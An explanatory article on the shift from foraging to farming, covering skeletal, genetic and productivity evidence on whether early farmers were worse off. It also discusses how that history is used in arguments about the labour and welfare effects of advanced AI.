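# What the shift from foraging to farming can and cannot tell us about advanced AI

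## What was the shift to farming, and why is it compared with advanced AI?

The shift to farming, which archaeologists call the Neolithic transition, was the change from foraging (hunting, gathering and fishing) to growing crops and keeping animals. Everyone foraged until the shift began about 12,000 years ago. By the first century AD, most people in most of the world farmed. Farming fed far denser populations than foraging could, and its harvests supported the growth of cities and states. Its reputation is mixed because many early farmers seem to have been shorter and sicker than the foragers before them.

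People now cite this history in arguments about advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of today's paid work at or above human level. Some expect such AI to hurt many workers at first but leave humanity better off in the end, and they cite the shifts to farming and industry as precedents. Others cite the same precedents as a warning. Both sides tend to call the shift to farming a "revolution", though it was much slower and patchier than that word suggests.

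### When and where farming began

Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, date the first domestication of plants and animals for food to between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended. They count at least eleven regions where it happened independently, in two main periods, from about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and from about 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. People domesticated wheat and goats in the hills of what are now south-eastern Turkey, western Iran and the Levant. Other groups domesticated maize and beans in Central America, potatoes and llamas in South America, rice and millet in China, and bananas and sugar cane in New Guinea.

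Farming began independently at least eleven times, so researchers can compare the cases and ask whether the same losses followed each time. They have mostly given up looking for a single cause of farming. According to *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a 2025 journal issue on the subject, farming began in places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains, and no single explanation fits them all.

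The shift was also slow. Wild wheat, barley and rice drop their seeds when ripe. Plants that keep their seeds do badly in the wild, but people who harvest with sickles gather a disproportionate share of those seeds, and the trait spreads when they sow part of the harvest. This could have happened without anyone intending it. Larson and colleagues estimate that the trait took about 2,000 to 4,000 years to become fixed in these cereals, and for many centuries before that people were sowing and tending plants that still looked wild.

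Even with domesticated crops, some societies took thousands of years to depend on farming. In Mexico domesticated plants appear by about 10,000 years ago, but farming villages only about 4,000 years ago. South Asia had domestic rice 9,000 years ago, but people there depended fully on farming only after 4,000 years ago, according to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*. In the wetlands of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany, communities lived largely by hunting, gathering and fishing, with some farming, until about 3000 BC, some 2,500 years after farmers settled the fertile soils just to the south. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, studied the genomes of 112 people from this area and found that about half their ancestry still came from foragers three thousand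 years after that share had fallen in most of Europe.

Researchers disagree about how common such mixed ways of life were. An older survey of 200 societies found very few that relied on agriculture for between 5 and 45 per cent of their living, which suggested that people either depended heavily on farming or barely farmed. The archaeologist Peter Bellwood takes a similar view of prehistory. According to *Mapping the Middle Ground between Foragers and Farmers*, he likens the adoption of farming to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, with no way back. Smith (2001), in *Low-Level Food Production*, objected that archaeologists had made the middle ground look empty by classing its inhabitants as "complex" foragers or "incipient" farmers. The largest count supports Smith's view. Ahedo, Zurro and colleagues (2021), in *Let's go fishing*, sorted 1,290 societies described by ethnographers and classed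 a quarter of them as mixed economies, all of which included fishing. They measured how evenly a society relied on all its sources of food, so a people who fished and farmed would count as mixed even if farming supplied half their diet. The societies are also recent, so the count shows that mixed economies can last but is little evidence of how many there were 8,000 years ago.

### From progress to "worst mistake"

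For much of the twentieth century scholars told the story as one of progress. V. Gordon Childe, the archaeologist who made the phrase "Neolithic revolution" famous, wrote that with farming man became "a creator emancipated from the whims of his environment", in words quoted in *Unlocking the origins and biology of domestic animals using ancient DNA*. On this view the advantages were obvious, and foragers took up farming as soon as they knew how. (Childe did know that the revolution was "the climax of a long process", as Smith points out. He thought the earlier steps were beyond the reach of archaeology.)

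The best-known attack on this view came from Jared Diamond, then a professor at the UCLA School of Medicine, in his *Discover* essay *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race* (1987). Diamond argued that living foragers such as the Bushmen of the Kalahari ate well and worked less than their farming neighbours. He admitted that this could not settle the matter, since such groups have lived beside farmers for thousands of years and may differ from the foragers of the ice age. So he turned to skeletons, and concluded from them that early farmers were worse fed and more diseased. He also argued that foragers store little food, so no ruling class can live off what others have gathered, whereas with farming "an elite became better off but most people became worse off".

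Diamond thought farming had harmed people in his own time as well as the first farmers. He called it a catastrophe "from which we have never recovered", and asked whether a reader would rather be a peasant in Ethiopia or a gatherer in the Kalahari. He thought well-fed Americans were an elite in a mostly poor world. This part of his argument depends on conditions in poor countries in 1987, so it can become outdated as those conditions change, unlike findings about ancient skeletons.

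The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the argument to a far larger public in *Sapiens*, where he called the agricultural revolution "history's biggest fraud". He wrote that the average farmer worked harder than the average forager and had a worse diet, while the extra food went into larger populations and "pampered elites". His example is the oasis of Jericho, which around 13,000 BC could support one band of about a hundred fairly healthy foragers. By 8500 BC it held a cramped village of a thousand people who suffered far more from disease and hunger. The change was an evolutionary success when measured by the number of people alive, but Harari thinks it left the individual villager worse off, though he grants that villages gave better shelter from animals, rain and cold.

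Unlike Diamond, he accepts that farming laid the foundations of modern affluence, but he denies that this answers the complaint. He imagines a three-year-old girl dying of malnutrition in first-century China after her father's crops have failed, and asks whether she would think her suffering worthwhile because people two thousand years later would have plenty to eat. This is a moral question that archaeological evidence cannot answer.

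Some of the verdict goes beyond the evidence. Harari says that farmers' lives were "less satisfying" than foragers' lives, but nobody can know this the way we can know about bad teeth. He acknowledges the difficulty in *A Day in the Life of Adam and Eve* (2018), another chapter of the book reposted online, where he notes that foragers left no written records and that mostly bones and stone tools survive. Others doubt that the losses can be added up at all. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, a reply to Diamond, concedes that farming brought more inequality and domination, but suspects that foragers may have had no less murder, rape and kidnapping, and declines to say whether the change was good or bad overall.

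The word "mistake" also suggests a choice, but nobody compared the two ways of life and picked the worse one. Harari himself describes a gradual change, in which people who camped for a few weeks to harvest wild wheat stayed longer over the generations until the camp became a village.

### How AI came into it

One influential version of the comparison with AI began as a statement about scale. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on the scale of AI's effects, not on which tasks it can do or whether the effects are good. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later complained that most people who encountered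 the definition misunderstood it, and tried to clarify it in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* that AI might change civilisation at least as much as farming and industry did, and that it was unclear to them whether the changes would go well or poorly.

Other writers draw on history to judge whether AI will make people's lives better. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that history shows technology improves lives. But Tony Lowes, an Irish environmental campaigner, argues in the Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* that farming raised the total wealth of societies while often leaving individuals with worse health and less autonomy for centuries,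 and that AI could do the same. He does not wish farming undone, however, and says that few people would.

So an optimist and a pessimist can agree on much of the history. To see where they part, it helps to break the argument into three claims:

1. Past transitions harmed the people who lived through them.
2. Later people gained more than those people lost.
3. Advanced AI will follow the same course.

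*Transitional harm* is the loss suffered by people who live while a new technology spreads, whatever happens to later generations. Testing for it means comparing people before and after the change, preferably in the same place. Farming is an awkward case because hardly anyone lived through the whole change. If a cereal took 2,000 to 4,000 years to domesticate, the process covered 80 to 160 generations of 25 years each, and the "loser" is a farmer compared with a remote ancestor she knew nothing about. By contrast, a hand-loom weaver in industrial Britain could remember better wages, and so could Lowes's friend if the software takes his job.

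Whether later people gained more than earlier people lost is partly a question of fact and partly one of value. The facts concern how much life improved, when, for whom, and whether the improvement came from farming or from something thousands of years later. The comparison also requires calculating the *net benefit*, which is gains minus losses for a stated group of people over a stated period. A change can have a net benefit over ten thousand years and a net loss over the first five thousand. Harari objects to doing this calculation at all if it lets one person's plenty cancel another's hunger.

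The prediction about AI could be wrong even if the historical claims are all correct. Farming and industry are two precedents, or a dozen if each separate origin of farming counts, and none of them involved a technology that could do most kinds of paid work. Whether they are a guide to AI depends on what caused the eventual gains and whether the same causes would operate again.

### Four ways of being better or worse off

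"Harm" and "gain" also need defining, since a person can be better off in one respect and worse off in another. Four respects matter here. *Health* covers nutrition, disease, injury and length of life. *Income and leisure* are what a person can consume and how much time is left after getting it; they are grouped because people can often trade one for the other. *Status* is a person's standing among others, including prestige, authority and rank. *Meaning* is the sense that one's life has purpose and that one's actions matter. Researchers measure it separately from life satisfaction, which is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10.

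What researchers can learn about each depends on what people left behind.

| | Bones and other remains | Written records | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Height, childhood malnutrition, anaemia, some infections, rough age at death | Births, deaths, causes of death | Illness and disability |
| Income and leisure | Diet and signs of heavy labour; hours only by inference | Wages, prices, working days | Income and use of time |
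| Status | Rich and poor graves, house sizes, gaps in health between ranks | Titles, property, legal rights | Where people place themselves |
| Meaning | Almost nothing direct | Letters and testimony, from the few who wrote | People's own answers |

The debate about early farming therefore centres on bones, and so on health, the one respect in which prehistoric people can be compared at all closely. But it would be a mistake to treat health as a measure of how people's lives changed in other respects. A village headman might have had worse teeth than his forager ancestors but an authority that none of them had. A farmer might have worked longer hours and yet, for all anyone can tell, taken pride in land that her grandparents cleared. Income can also rise while rank falls, as when a craftsman loses his trade and finds better-paid work as a labourer.

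In the debate about AI, income and meaning are the two things people most often expect to diverge. In a passage quoted in Hanania's *Humans Were Never in Control* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes a future that futurists hope for, in which output grows a hundredfold or even a thousandfold and most people still have little to look forward to. Hanania found the complaint annoying. Skeletons and grave goods can't show whether early farmers felt a comparable loss, and the nearest evidence comes from peoples who had to give up a way of life in recorded times.

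## Were early farmers less healthy than foragers?

Skeletons suggest that early farmers were less healthy than foragers in many places, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than Diamond and Harari described. The best evidence comes from Europe, where early farmers were about four centimetres shorter than the foragers before them, probably in part because of genetic differences. In some other regions, people became shorter before they began farming or stayed about the same height throughout. Diseases caught from animals became more common in Europe and Asia, but the rise appears thousands of years after the first farmers.

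### How to read a skeleton

Archaeologists judge the health of prehistoric people mainly from adult height, defects in tooth enamel, porous patches on the skull, tooth decay and injuries.

Researchers estimate height from the long bones, usually the thigh bone, with a separate equation for each sex. Children who go hungry or often fall ill grow less, so short stature in adults suggests a hard childhood, though it may simply be inherited. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) puts the inherited share of height variation at about 80 per cent in many modern populations.

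Enamel defects are grooves across the surface of a tooth that form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth. Because enamel does not regrow, the grooves are permanent. Porous lesions are clusters of tiny holes, typically a millimetre across or less, in the roof of the eye sockets or the vault of the skull. Archaeologists long attributed them to anaemia, but most now treat them as a sign of unspecified childhood stress, since poor diet, infection and injury can all cause them.

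Tooth decay is mainly evidence about diet. Bacteria in the mouth turn starch and sugar into acid, so people who live on cereals tend to have more cavities, regardless of their general health. Injuries include broken bones and weapon wounds, and signs of healing show whether the person survived them.

Many illnesses leave no mark on bone, including fevers that kill within days and most cases of heart disease and diabetes. People who live by foraging or small-scale farming today largely avoid heart disease and diabetes, according to Stieglitz (2024) in *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*.

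### The older consensus

In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a volume of regional studies that became the standard reference for the view that farming damaged health. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that work from the 1980s associated the shift to farming with shorter adults and more bone disease in many regions, and that later studies have largely confirmed this, with occasional exceptions. A systematic review cited in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found declining height in 14 analyses covering Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas.

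Some estimates of the loss in height are large. Marciniak and colleagues cite earlier work estimating that the first farmers of western Europe were shorter than the foragers before them, by about 8 cm for women and 14 cm for men. In the eastern Mediterranean, the estimated differences were about 11 cm for women and 8 cm for men. *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* cites an estimate that men in South Asia became about 9 cm shorter after people began producing food, though the skeletons there are unevenly spread over time and place.

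Enamel defects often became more common too. In a prehistoric population in Illinois, 45 per cent of foragers had them, compared with 60 per cent of people during the transition to farming and 80 per cent of farmers (cited in Shimakura, 2025, *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*). Along the Nile, the figure rose from about 40 to 70 per cent when farming arrived.

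Researchers usually attribute the decline to both diet and infection. A few staple crops supply a narrower range of nutrients than a forager's diet and can all fail at once. People in permanent villages also live close to each other, their waste and their animals, which helps infections spread.

The damage could last for thousands of years. Shimakura examined the remains of 262 people from the Hamrin Basin in Iraq, the oldest from about 5000 BC. Around 70 to 80 per cent had porous eye sockets until the first century AD, but only 47 per cent did after about AD 630. Enamel defects fell to 52 per cent after the same date, from a peak of 86 per cent between 2000 and 1500 BC. People had farmed in Mesopotamia since around 8500 BC, so if its first farmers were in poor health, improvement took some nine thousand years. The collection contains no foragers to compare them with, so this remains uncertain.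 *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 adults from central and south-eastern Europe, describes impaired growth after farming arrived, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Health recovered sooner along the Nile. At Kerma, in Nubia, only about 20 per cent of people had enamel defects between 2100 and 1500 BC, half the rate among the region's earlier foragers.

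Most of these comparisons share a weakness, which is that the first farmers of a region were often not descended from its foragers. Farmers from the Near East migrated into much of Europe and largely replaced or absorbed the people there, so a fall in average height could mean that children were growing up hungrier or that shorter people had moved in.

### How much of the height gap was inherited?

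Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by using bones and DNA from the same individuals. They studied 167 adults from across Europe who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. Twenty-three were foragers and 46 came from the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers. The rest lived in the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

First they estimated each person's height from the long bones. Forager women averaged 157.3 cm and forager men 168.6 cm, while Neolithic women averaged 151.0 cm and Neolithic men 164.5 cm. After adjusting for the mix of men and women, the early farmers were about 4 cm shorter.

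Next they calculated a polygenic score for each person, which is a prediction from DNA. Geneticists who study living people have found many places in the genome where one variant goes with slightly greater height. The score adds up the effects of the variants a person carried, using estimates from modern Europeans. The researchers then fitted a line through all 167 people:

height = a + b × (polygenic score) + c × (sex) + residual

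The residual is how many centimetres taller or shorter a person was than this line predicts. Foragers averaged 1.96 cm above the line and early farmers 1.87 cm below it, a gap of 3.82 cm allowing for rounding. (Some online copies of the abstract print "23.82 cm", with a 2 in place of the minus sign.) If the two groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a hundred (P = 0.040). The estimate is imprecise because the sample includes so few foragers, and the spread of heights implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.2 to 7.4 cm.

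The comparison therefore controls for sex and for the part of inherited height that the score captures. The researchers also checked that latitude and longitude did not explain the result. But the score accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation in height in this sample, so it could have missed much of the inherited difference between foragers and farmers.

To deal with this, Marciniak and colleagues added four measures of each person's overall genetic ancestry. The gap between foragers and farmers shrank to 2.82 cm, and a gap that large would now arise by chance about one time in eight (P = 0.12). The later recovery in height, measured relative to expectation, shrank even more. People after the Neolithic were 2.21 cm taller than early farmers without the ancestry measures, but only 0.38 cm taller with them. So people may have become taller in the Copper and Bronze Ages largely because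 migrants from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas brought genes for height. Marciniak and colleagues warn that this second analysis overcorrects, because ancestry and the polygenic score partly measure the same thing, and that the results should still be read cautiously.

Predictions of height from ancient DNA also vary with the modern genetic estimates used to make them. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* reports that predicted differences between ancient European populations shrank greatly, and the order of the populations changed, when researchers replaced an older set of estimates with one that corrected better for ancestry. Marciniak and colleagues used estimates from the UK Biobank, the source of the better-corrected set, but any such comparison still depends on how well modern estimates apply to people who lived thousands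 of years ago.

Studies with larger samples suggest a smaller effect. An earlier study discussed by Marciniak and colleagues compared about 1,100 skeletons with about 1,100 ancient genomes, mostly from different people, and found that European foragers just before farming and the farmers who followed had similar heights and similar genetic scores. In *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence*, Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025) measured the thigh bones of 659 people from across western Eurasia whose genomes had been published, nearly four times as many people as Marciniak's team had. They found farmers "only modestly shorter" than the foragers before them, and attributed the difference "at least partly" to genes.

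The two teams disagree less than their summaries suggest. The height gap that Marciniak's team found is also modest once the model accounts for ancestry, and the other team's phrase "at least partly" allows that worse childhood conditions may have contributed. Early European farmers probably lost a few centimetres of height at most to hunger and disease. The losses of 8 to 14 cm in older comparisons almost certainly overstate the effect of poor health.

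### Where height fell and where it did not

Europe is a poor guide to the rest of the world, because most of its farming came from elsewhere. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) compares 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. It sorts them by date instead of using labels such as "Neolithic", which covers different ways of life in different places. In most regions, people had become shorter before they began farming. Average height across all seven was lowest between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago and then rose.

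| Region | How farming began | What happened to height |
|---|---|---|
| Levant | Locally, over millennia | Men became shorter from 20,000 to 9,000 years ago, then stable; women roughly stable |
| China | Locally, over millennia | Stable, except for a fall among women after 3,000 years ago |
| Southern Europe | Fairly fast, through migrants and local adoption | Fell from 10,000 to 6,000 years ago, then stable |
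| Central Europe | Mainly through migrants | Rose from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, most clearly among men |
| Northern Europe | Late, with long contact between foragers and farmers | Rose from about 7,000 years ago |
| Nile valley | As a package from the Levant | No clear trend |
| South Asia | A mixture of local and foreign crops | Fell over most of the past 10,000 years |

Stock and colleagues suggest that people fared better where they domesticated local species over thousands of years and kept foraging. The Levant and China fit that idea. But farming may not have been harmless in the Levant, where men kept getting shorter until about 9,000 years ago, when farming was already well established. The team also had no matching DNA for most of the bones, so migration could explain some of these trends, as it may in Marciniak's data.

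They propose that milk caused the rise in central and northern Europe. Most people in the world lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, by adulthood. In northern Europe, where crops from the Near East grew badly and cattle mattered more, natural selection favoured a genetic variant that preserves this ability through life. Fresh milk contains a growth factor that cheese and yogurt largely lack, so people who could drink it may have grown taller as well as getting more calories. Micó Pérez and colleagues support part of this: in their ancient sample, the variant was associated with an extra 0.20 standard deviations of height, or about 1.3 cm if heights varied as much as in Marciniak's sample. The variant has no such effect today.

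The timing fits less well. Height in central Europe began to rise about 8,000 years ago, while Stock and colleagues date the spread of the milk variant to between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, with the strongest selection after 3,000 years ago. They acknowledge that diet may have changed people's bodies before it changed their genes. Milk may well have contributed to the rise, but the variant is very unlikely to have started it.

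### The osteological paradox

Porous skulls and grooved teeth are hard to interpret for a different reason. In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out that a cemetery with more such lesions may hold people who were healthier, a problem researchers call the osteological paradox.

Suppose a hundred children in each of two villages catch the same severe infection. In the first village the children are weak, and 60 die within days, before their bones can react. The 40 survivors develop bone lesions. In the second village the children are well fed, so only 10 die and the other 90 develop lesions. An archaeologist who counts lesions would find more than twice as many in the second village and might conclude that its people were sicker. The dead are also an unrepresentative sample of the living, since every child's skeleton comes from someone who did not survive childhood.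 And a growing population buries more children because it has more of them, so a low average age at death can reflect high fertility.

Researchers can only solve this problem by learning what a lesion meant for people while they were alive. In *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025) studied such lesions in the Tsimane, who grow starchy crops, fish and hunt in the Bolivian Amazon. Nearly a quarter of Tsimane die before adulthood. The researchers used head scans of 375 adults aged about 40 and over, and up to two decades of medical records. They found porous eye sockets in 6 per cent of these adults and a porous skull vault in 12 per cent.

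The two lesions differed in how they related to health. Adults with porous eye sockets had about 31 per cent fewer B cells (which make antibodies) and about half as many of the fresh T cells that the body needs against new infections, but these findings rest on only seven people with the lesion. The lesion was also rarer at older ages, as expected if people with it died sooner, although the holes may also heal with time. Adults with porous eye sockets had an estimated 2.4 times the risk of tuberculosis of others, but the plausible range ran from 0.6 to 7.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Holes in the skull vault did not predict any of the health measures, and neither lesion was related to anaemia in adults.

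So porous eye sockets probably do indicate poorer health, as archaeologists had assumed, and Anderson and colleagues think they may have understated the harm because they could not scan people it had killed before 40. Counts of holes in the vault are much weaker evidence. This matters for early Europe because vault lesions were the most common of the three markers among Marciniak's early farmers, appearing in 15 of 22 people, while enamel defects appeared in only 7 of 25. In the Bronze Age, when people had regained their height, the pattern reversed, with vault lesions in 4 of 17 and enamel defects in 13 of 17. Lesions also hardly predicted how far a person fell short of their expected height, so height and lesions can give different answers about health from the same graves.

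### Did epidemics begin with farming?

The usual account is that crowded villages and domestic animals helped infections spread. Researchers can now test it by looking for the DNA of microbes in ancient teeth and bones. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched the remains of 1,313 people who lived over some 37,000 years. They found most groups of microbes throughout that period, and a probable case of diphtheria from about 11,000 years ago. They detected infections that people catch from animals only from about 6,500 years ago, with a peak about 5,000 years ago.

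Sikora and colleagues take this as direct evidence that keeping livestock led to more infectious disease. The dates suggest that the increase mostly affected later people. Farmers in the Near East had already kept animals for millennia by 5,000 years ago, and the peak coincides with the migration of herders from the steppe into Europe. The lack of early detections doesn't rule out earlier disease, though, because teeth and bones preserve traces of only some infections. The team found no tuberculosis, for example, but does not think its method could readily detect it.

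Changes in human genes also point to infection. A variant that protects against some viruses was almost absent in Europe before 8,000 years ago but reached a frequency of 37 per cent by 6,000 years ago, according to *Natural Selection of a Virus-Protective FUT2 Variant Following the Transition to Agriculture*, which draws on 4,343 ancient genomes. Selection by disease could explain this rise, but the arrival of farmers who already carried the variant could explain part of it.

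Plague had seemed to fit the usual account well. Researchers had found its bacterium in several generations of Scandinavian farmers from around the time of the "Neolithic decline", a long fall in northern Europe's population between about 5,300 and 4,900 years ago. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues, 2026) connects a break in the population of northern France with the same decline. Other researchers blame the decline on failing harvests, or doubt that the early strains of plague were deadly. Those strains lacked the gene that lets fleas spread the disease efficiently, and some researchers thought they caused little more than a stomach infection.

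The evidence that early plague strains could kill comes from foragers. In *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago*, Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues (2026) sequenced DNA from 46 people in four cemeteries along the Angara River in Siberia. Archaeologists call the period Late Neolithic, but in Siberia the term refers to pottery, bows and ground stone tools rather than farming. These people fished and hunted, and their only domestic animals were dogs. Macleod told CIDRAP that they had no contact with farmers or herders (*Ancient DNA reveals a plague outbreak in Siberia 5,500 years ago*).

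Eighteen of the 46 (39 per cent) carried the plague bacterium. Tests on known plague victims from medieval London detected it in only 20 per cent of samples, so the true share at Baikal was probably higher. The cases fall into two outbreaks four to six centuries apart. At the largest cemetery, Ust'-Ida I, the team built family trees from the DNA and found that the ages at death of parents, children and siblings were consistent with their all dying at about the same time, within a single generation. More than half of the graves held several people, with no sign that anyone had reopened them to add a body later. Deaths were unusually concentrated among children, especially those aged 8 to 11.

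This is strong evidence that a lethal epidemic did not require farming, villages or livestock, but it doesn't show how often foragers suffered one. The strains in the two outbreaks differ slightly, which fits two separate infections from wild animals (marmots are the main carriers in the region today). If so, plague may have spread through related families and died out, whereas a denser farming population could have kept it going. The Baikal foragers' DNA implies a breeding population of roughly 18,000, and people in cemeteries up to 340 km apart shared recent ancestors, so these were not small isolated bands. Movement between groups may have mattered as much as crowding for the spread of disease.

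### Injuries and violence

People who do physical work get hurt, and many old fractures have nothing to do with fighting. Stieglitz reports that 36 per cent of Tsimane men in one comparison had a fractured vertebra in the upper back, against 11 per cent of men in Los Angeles. Among women the figures were 18 and 9 per cent. Eighty per cent of Tsimane recalled accidentally cutting themselves badly enough to stop work, typically for a week and in one case for 300 days. Early farmers cleared land and built houses with stone tools, and foragers hunted and butchered with them, so both must have had many such accidents.

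Violence is easiest to identify when a weapon point remains in the bone or a skull fracture matches the shape of an axe. There are clear cases among both foragers and early farmers. At Jebel Sahaba in northern Sudan, foragers buried about sixty people more than 13,000 years ago, and many of the skeletons have wounds from stone-tipped weapons, some of which had healed before a later attack. At Talheim in south-western Germany, attackers killed 34 early farmers about 7,000 years ago, mostly with blows to the head, and left men, women and children in a single pit.

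Cases like these show that neither way of life was peaceful, but not how common killing was. Archaeologists notice and publish massacres more readily than ordinary graves, a fatal spear wound to the belly may leave no mark on the skeleton, and mobile foragers left few large cemeteries to count. The suspicion in the reply to Diamond, that foragers killed each other as often as farmers did, is therefore reasonable, but two sites cannot confirm it.

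## Why did farming spread if it left many people worse off?

Farming probably spread because farmers raised more children than foragers did and fed more people from the same land, so it could spread without improving each person's life. In most of Europe, farmers migrated into foragers' territory and came to outnumber them, so farming didn't depend on many foragers there choosing to take it up. Why anyone began farming is harder to explain, and researchers still disagree about it.

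### Did farming produce more food for the same work?

The simplest explanation would be that an hour of farming produced more food than an hour of hunting or gathering. The poor health of early farmers doesn't rule this out, since crowding and livestock could have caused it, as the economist Samuel Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011).

So Bowles estimated the productivity of the two ways of life directly. For *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011), he gathered figures on recent foragers and on farmers who used hand tools and mostly had plenty of land, along with some archaeological data. He counted all the work that goes into a meal:

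calories per hour = (K × f × c) ÷ (H × (p + s))

Here K is the harvest in kilograms, f is the share of it that people can eat, c is the calories in a kilogram, and H is the hours spent growing it. Processing, such as husking and grinding, takes p hours for each hour in the field, and s is the whole harvest divided by what remains after spoilage and setting aside seed. Suppose an hour in the field produces 3,000 edible calories. If processing takes another hour, and the farmer must grow 1.25 kg of grain to have 1 kg left, the real return is 3,000 ÷ (1 + 1.25), or about 1,330 calories an hour.

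On average, cereals returned 1,041 calories an hour and wild foods 1,662, so farming yielded about three-fifths as much. Bowles adjusted for the months that farmers wait for a harvest and for their dependence on a few crops. He estimated that the risk of bad years was as bad for farmers as losing 8 per cent of their food, and for foragers as losing 2 per cent. These adjustments lowered farming's relative yield only slightly.

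The sample is small, and the difference was only marginally significant in one of Bowles's two statistical tests. But most of the biases favour farming. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers live mostly on land that farmers didn't want. The main bias in the other direction is that the first farmers may have had more land to choose from, and Bowles raised the farmers' returns by 8 per cent to allow for this. The three-fifths figure is rough, but the first farmers are very unlikely to have got much more food for their work than foragers did. They did get more food from each hectare, which mattered more for the spread of farming.

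### Why would anyone start?

A forager could start farming without giving up foraging. Suppose a family spends most of its time on game and nuts that yield 2,000 calories an hour, and its last few hours each week on small wild seeds that yield 800. If cereals yield 1,000 calories an hour, the family gains by growing them in place of gathering seeds, but not in place of hunting and gathering nuts. Bowles finds this a convincing explanation of how people began to farm a little. It doesn't explain why they came to depend on farming, because each wild food a family gives up yields more per hour than the one before. Once a family forages only for the best game and nuts, it has little reason to replace them with more cereal.

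Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, argues that people settled down to get a steadier supply of food. Changes in the Earth's orbit made the seasons more extreme, and by 12,000 years ago sunlight in the northern hemisphere varied more over the year than it had for 50,000 years. Matranga's model shows how this could lead a band to settle. The band can live on a hill or in a valley. In July the hill provides 1 + σ units of food and the valley none. In December the hill provides 1 − σ and the valley 1 − σ + γ, where σ is how seasonal the climate is and γ is what the band gains by moving to the valley for the winter. A band that stays on the hill and stores food can eat 1 unit in each month.

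Extra food matters more to hungry people, so the model adds up the logarithms of what the band eats in each of the two months. By this measure, moving beats settling only if (1 + σ) × (1 − σ + γ) is greater than 1. Suppose γ is 0.2. In a mild climate, with σ at 0.3, a mobile band eats 1.3 units and then 0.9. The product is 1.17, so the band keeps moving. In a harsher climate, with σ at 0.8, it eats 1.8 units and then 0.4. The product is 0.72, so the band settles. Settling cuts its total food from 2.2 units to 2, but the band no longer goes hungry in December. It can then learn to farm beside its stores. If this is right, the first settlers ate less on average and still had good reason to prefer settled life.

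The evidence fits the theory fairly well. In Matranga's main estimate, places with an 8°C wider gap between summer and winter temperatures took up farming about 1,500 years earlier (the article's introduction gives 1,000 years). But when the analysis compares only nearby places, the effect appears for rainfall instead of temperature. Matranga also checked four predictions against the archaeology of seven places where farming began independently, and 22 of the 28 checks matched. The clearest exceptions were Mexico and eastern North America, where people grew crops before they settled.

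Matranga also reports that early farmers' bones lack the growth arrest lines that form when children's food supply is very uneven. This is hard to reconcile with the grooves in tooth enamel that became more common with farming in Illinois and along the Nile, although infections may have caused many of those. Stored food helps more with winter, which comes every year, than with drought. Bowles calculates that if a farmer kept two years' grain, losses to rot, pests and theft would roughly cancel the benefit of the extra security. Early farmers may therefore have avoided a hungry season every year but suffered an occasional disastrous one.

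In *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, Bowles and Choi (2019) offer another explanation for why people started farming, which is that it made owning things easier. They argue that foragers everywhere understood that plants grow from seeds, yet farming began independently perhaps a dozen times at most. They think sharing held it back. In many foraging groups, anyone may use the territory, and a hunter who kills a large animal must share the meat. If neighbours can claim a crop in the same way, the person who spent months growing it gains little. Anthropologists recorded such claims on the crops and animals of would-be farmers among the !Kung of Botswana and the Batek of Malaysia.

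Private property would solve this problem, but nobody can introduce it alone, since you would have to keep fighting for your grain if no one else accepts that it is yours. Bowles and Choi model this with a game that biologists use to study animal conflict. "Hawks" fight over every resource, "Doves" always give way, and "Bourgeois" players fight only for what they already hold. If everyone can see who holds what, a group of Bourgeois players rarely fights, and a newcomer who plays Hawk or Dove does worse than the rest of the group. If possession is unclear, the arrangement breaks down. It is usually clear who holds a field, a house or a penned goat, but rarely who holds a herd of wild gazelle. Property was therefore easier to maintain once people farmed, and it made farming worth the effort.

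In Bowles and Choi's account, the first farmers were foragers who had already settled in places rich in wild food and owned houses and stores. Farming could benefit them even if it produced less food per hour, because it reduced conflict. The model shows that this could have happened, but the evidence that it did is weaker. Ownership left few traces before writing existed, so Bowles and Choi have to infer it from the remains of houses, private stores and garden plots.

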